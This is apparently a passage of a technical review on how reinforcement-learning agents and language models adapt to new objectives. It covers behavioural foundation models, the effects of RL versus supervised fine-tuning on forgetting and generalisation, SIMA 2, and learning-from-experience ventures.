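Choosing a better task vector can't fix other weaknesses. One comes from the made-up objectives used in training. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) showed in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that agents learn less from random task vectors as the number of features grows. Suppose a robot's possible behaviours differ along only two of 50 feature directions. A random task vector of length 1 has on average 2/50 of its squared length in those two directions, so differences in reward between good and bad behaviour shrink to about a fifth of what they could be. With 1,000 features they shrink to about a twentieth, and training noise can hide them.

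The remedy is to derive the objectives from the recorded behaviour. The algorithm picks a stretch of it, adds up the discounted features and uses the direction of the total as a task vector, which rewards acting that way. This raised performance on new rewards by 20% on average. Mixing random task vectors back in generally lowered it.

An agent trained this way might do worse than before on unusual objectives, like several of the Frostbite goals. The researchers acknowledge that behaviours which are possible but rare in the recordings may be underrepresented. The experiments did not test unusual objectives. They used rewards for things like walking, running and jumping, which resemble what the recordings contain.

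Poor data coverage also causes errors after training. The policy for a new reward may lead the agent into states that the recordings hardly include, where its predictions are unreliable and often too optimistic. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) use the forward and backward networks to estimate how much more often a policy would visit each recorded state than the agent that made the recordings did. They then search for a task vector expected to yield high reward within the recorded states. This kind of adjustment cannot provide information about states missing from the recordings. The paper reports consistent gains, but Tu and colleagues got mixed results with the method on OGBench. Success rose from 8% to 34% in one set of robot-arm tasks and fell from 52% to 42% in a large maze, while the average hardly changed.

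Forward-backward training is also unstable because the policies and the forward network depend on each other. The network has to predict where the policies lead, so a change in either shifts the other's target. Zheng and colleagues tested for this using the fact that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, should leave the best policy unchanged. In small test environments, ordinary forward-backward training had difficulty converging on a solution that passed this test.

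The simpler alternative learns to predict which states one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, will visit. It then improves on that policy once for each new reward. The result isn't guaranteed to be optimal, even in theory, but it would be good enough in the corridor. An agent walking at random reaches C sooner from nearby cells, so those cells have higher values, and stepping towards the higher value leads to C. Across ten sets of simulated tasks, the simpler method did 24% better on average than the original. At present, then, a modest improvement on a well-predicted policy can work better than training that aims for an optimal policy and fails to find it.

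### Unknown rewards and changed rules

These methods all need someone to label a sample of states with the new reward. A programmer with a formula can do this easily, but it is hard when the reward is a person's approval, which the agent discovers only by acting. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) let the agent find the task vector by trial and error. At each step, the agent chooses a task vector that is expected either to earn a high reward or to lead to features whose weights are still uncertain, then updates its estimate from the reward it receives. They have shown this only in a 9×9 grid.

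Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used an earlier method of this kind in a grid of coloured cells in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. When the layout was fixed, pretrained agents could adapt to new rewards over six practice episodes. When the agents had to train on several layouts, their performance collapsed, because the same action led to different places in different layouts and the agents could not tell which one they were in. AdA, by contrast, can work out new rules within a few attempts but receives a description of its goal.

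Adding a network that infers the current rules from recent experience restored much of the lost ability. For a simulated humanoid that trained under varying wind and gravity, it also reduced the average error in imitating movements from 133 to 122. A humanoid that trained under constant conditions had an average error of 117.

Grigsby and colleagues then combined this network with ordinary training on a set of known rewards. The resulting agent, MetaBFM, could match agents trained only on those rewards and also adapt to rewards outside the set. Designers can therefore train an agent on the objectives they foresee while also preparing it for others.

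## Language models given reinforcement learning after pretraining

Today's leading AI agents also begin without a task reward. Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, then train it with reinforcement learning. The text records people pursuing many different aims, so the resulting model is not a single-reward agent. These models therefore show what reinforcement learning does to a network that already has broad skills, but not what would happen to a DQN given a new objective.

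### An instruction as the goal

During reinforcement learning, the model observes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and each new token is an action. An instruction in the prompt works like the goal input of a goal-conditioned agent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup for tasks with checkable answers. The model writes a complete response, and a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training maximises the average reward over many prompts. After training, a user can set a new goal by writing a new prompt, but a developer has to train the model again to change what counts as a good response.

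As with XLand agents, one could say that the model has a single broad objective, which is to follow the prompt. English can express far more goals than XLand's language, including "touch the blue floor exactly once", but the model can't necessarily achieve every goal that a prompt can state.

Many recent studies use a training method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Fresh Kangaroo agents had the same problem when they never reached the joey.

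### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

Two controlled studies trained models only on mathematics and then tested them on other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used maths problems from the same collection and added a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT.

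The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after each kind of training (RL for reinforcement learning, SFT for supervised fine-tuning).

| Test | Qwen, 2025: RL | Qwen, 2025: SFT | Qwen, 2026: RL | Qwen, 2026: SFT | Gemma, 2026: RL | Gemma, 2026: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +39.0 | +18.8 | +48.7 | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | −7.8 | +5.9 | −10.6 | +0.3 | −21.6 |
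| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +57.9 | +11.8 | +7.5 | −4.3 | −19.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −26.9 | −6.6 | −44.2 | −1.2 | −45.4 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −33.4 | −6.7 | −35.8 | −1.0 | −61.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning harmed performance outside mathematics much more than reinforcement learning did. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 existing models and concluded that reinforcement learning generalises well across domains. However, in later results, reinforcement learning on maths improved Qwen's programming and planning but made it worse at following instructions, and it lowered Gemma's planning score. On a test of using software tools, it lowered Qwen's score from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%.

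Some of these changes probably reflect how a model answers more than what it can do. The same untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other, so much of the 54.7-point gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Both models scored exactly 0 on HaluEval after supervised fine-tuning in the 2026 study. HaluEval asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score above 0. The models had most likely stopped giving usable answers, and may have kept more of the underlying skill than their scores suggest.

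### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. A fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old skills. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers. As the new skill improved, scores on the other tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but dropped substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

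Their explanation is that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original behaviour than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in words 30% of the time, correctly in equations 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both kinds of correct answer, so the model might end up using words 75% of the time and equations 25% of the time, which keeps the original ratio of three to one. If all the examples for supervised fine-tuning use equations, the model moves towards using equations 100% of the time. Both models now answer correctly, but the second differs much more from the original.

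Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to a response y, and the average is over the original model's responses to prompts x from the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks.

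In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage does not depend on reward itself.

Staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee that other skills survive, however. Cheng and colleagues analysed a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their theory, training leaves only the strategies that the training tasks favour most, and keeps their relative probabilities. The chance of picking a strategy that works on some other task becomes

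P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the original model. Suppose that it uses four strategies on the other task with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that maths training favours the first and third. If only the third works, success rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If only the second works, success falls from 0.3 to 0. The same training can therefore help with one new objective and ruin another, depending on which strategies they share with mathematics.

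### New skills or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing skills easier to use, most of a redirected model's competence must come from pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

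Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given more. This held across mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not given them new ways of reasoning.

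One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that, by this measure, the trained models did better than the original models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, but only for a few very hard problems. On AIME 2024, the original model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge.

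The later results of Cheng and colleagues point both ways. These are Qwen's scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Test | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet, a planning puzzle | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the changes at 1,024 attempts amount to two problems lost in one year and two gained in the other. The BoxNet gain is more convincing, and it was on a task that the training did not include.

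Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a response the improvement arises. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model alongside a copy trained by reinforcement learning. The original model wrote the solution, but they used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which happened for about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the original model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

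The original network could evidently carry out most of the steps in a good solution but often made a wrong choice along the way. This resembles the behavioural foundation models that already had good policies for a maze but needed a better task vector to use them. The comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues needed the fully trained model to identify which tokens to replace. They also tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these did not have the same effect.

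Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can go further. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this training can build a new ability by improving the simpler skills that the ability requires. If a task has eight steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole task in fewer than 2% of attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds in 43% of attempts without having learned any new step.

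Reinforcement learning can redirect a language model to a new objective only if the model succeeds often enough to receive some reward. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small language models and found that models which had mastered every component of a task could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the components let reinforcement learning make large gains. Success on a new objective therefore depends on both whether the existing network has the necessary skills and whether it ever combines them correctly.

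### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Gemini, Google's pretrained language model that can also process images, to play 3D video games. These games are closer to the earlier agents' setting than mathematics and programming, which take place in text. The agent sees the screen and produces keyboard presses and mouse movements. It learned first from recordings of people playing, paired with written instructions, and then through reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning task combined a saved point in a game, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction.

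In the games used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to human players. The team also tested it on ASKA, a survival game about Vikings, and Minecraft, neither of which it had trained on. It outperformed the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts in about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks, so the tasks were not easy.

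Much of the flexibility with instructions came from the pretrained model. SIMA 2 learned to act on English instructions but could also follow instructions in French, German and Chinese. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that this meant the red one. Newt, by contrast, almost always failed to push an object when the instruction called it by an unfamiliar name.

With pretraining but no training on game actions, the same small Gemini model succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and a larger one in 7.0%. SIMA 2's full training also weakened other skills. Relative to the original model's scores, its scores were 8% lower in programming, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science.

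These results are better evidence about new surroundings than about new objectives. Gathering wood, fighting and building are common goals in the training games as well as in ASKA and Minecraft, and Gemini had probably read a great deal about Minecraft. A test closer to the Frostbite challenge would keep the agent in a familiar game and give it a goal its training never rewarded, such as finishing a fight with as little health as possible.

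SIMA Team also had SIMA 2 practise in ASKA. Gemini scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. Over several rounds, its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose past 50. This removes one obstacle to giving an agent a new objective, because nobody has to program a reward function or label a sample of states. A written description of the objective is enough, provided that the scoring model scores the results correctly.

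### The case for learning from experience

Some leading researchers think that AI should rely less on human text. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger, for example, needs to perceive, move, plan and remember where it left its nuts. On this view, even a single reward could produce flexible skills, because an agent in a complicated world would have to achieve many subgoals to earn it.

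The single-reward agents in Atari and Hex did not become flexible in this way, but that doesn't refute the proposal, because their environments were small and required little variety. However, an agent that handles many subgoals to earn one reward might still be unable to pursue them on request. The maze mouse, for example, could find cheese in many places, but researchers had to edit its activations to choose its destination.

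In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, with rewards based more on measurable consequences than on people's opinions of their answers. A user could set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system would turn it into a reward based on signals such as heart rate and sleep. The reward function would therefore not be fixed, and the agent would need to handle changing objectives as part of its normal training.

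Silver has since founded a company to pursue this idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In a press release on Morningstar, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. Sequoia Capital says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the approach uses no pre-training and no imitation.

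EQT Ventures, another investor, says the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In June 2026, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was valued at $5 billion and had hired people from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. These announcements describe plans and resources but include no results that could be used to judge the approach.

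Sutton is also building a company around learning from experience. He left the start-up Keen in July 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*) and founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. They want agents to keep learning after deployment. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models are about a quarter of intelligence and calls the forgetting of old skills "totally curable". If he is right about forgetting, an agent could learn a series of new objectives without losing what it learned from earlier ones. It would still have to learn each new objective, and old knowledge could interfere, as it did for the robot arms.

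### What pretraining supplies

The main reply is that an agent needs some competence before rewards can teach it anything. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, say that learning from experience alone is "not yet practical" for language models, because an untrained model has so many possible actions that it almost never earns a reward. A model choosing at random from 100,000 tokens, for instance, has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of producing a particular three-token answer.

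To measure the effect of pretraining, researchers trained small models to predict moves in human chess games, showed them worked examples of puzzles, and then trained them on more puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The better a model had predicted human moves, the better it played after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

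The experiment also adds to the debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

Chess fits this reply poorly, because AlphaZero became superhuman without any human games. But it had the rules, a programmed search and an opponent of equal strength, and many real tasks provide none of these. Its success is also little evidence of reusable skill, as the Hex networks' failure at Misère showed.

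Agents can also learn reusable skills without text. XLand agents learned from experience alone and could switch between many goals, and Meta Motivo, which was pretrained without a task reward, could then pursue new rewards. Like language models, these agents had varied training. An agent without text could get the same benefit from a sufficiently varied world, but someone would have to build that world or let the agent learn in the real one, whereas human text already describes an immense range of goals and ways to achieve them.

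Developers combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, and the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning has grown, though companies publish little about it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining. DeepSeek reported later that year that its budget for training after pretraining had passed 10% of the pretraining cost. Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share for reinforcement learning in their chess models rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and the estimate is for solving chess puzzles on the first attempt. The best share for a model that must handle unforeseen objectives could be quite different, especially since additional pretraining often widened the range of puzzles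 that the larger models could solve in 16 attempts more than reinforcement learning did.
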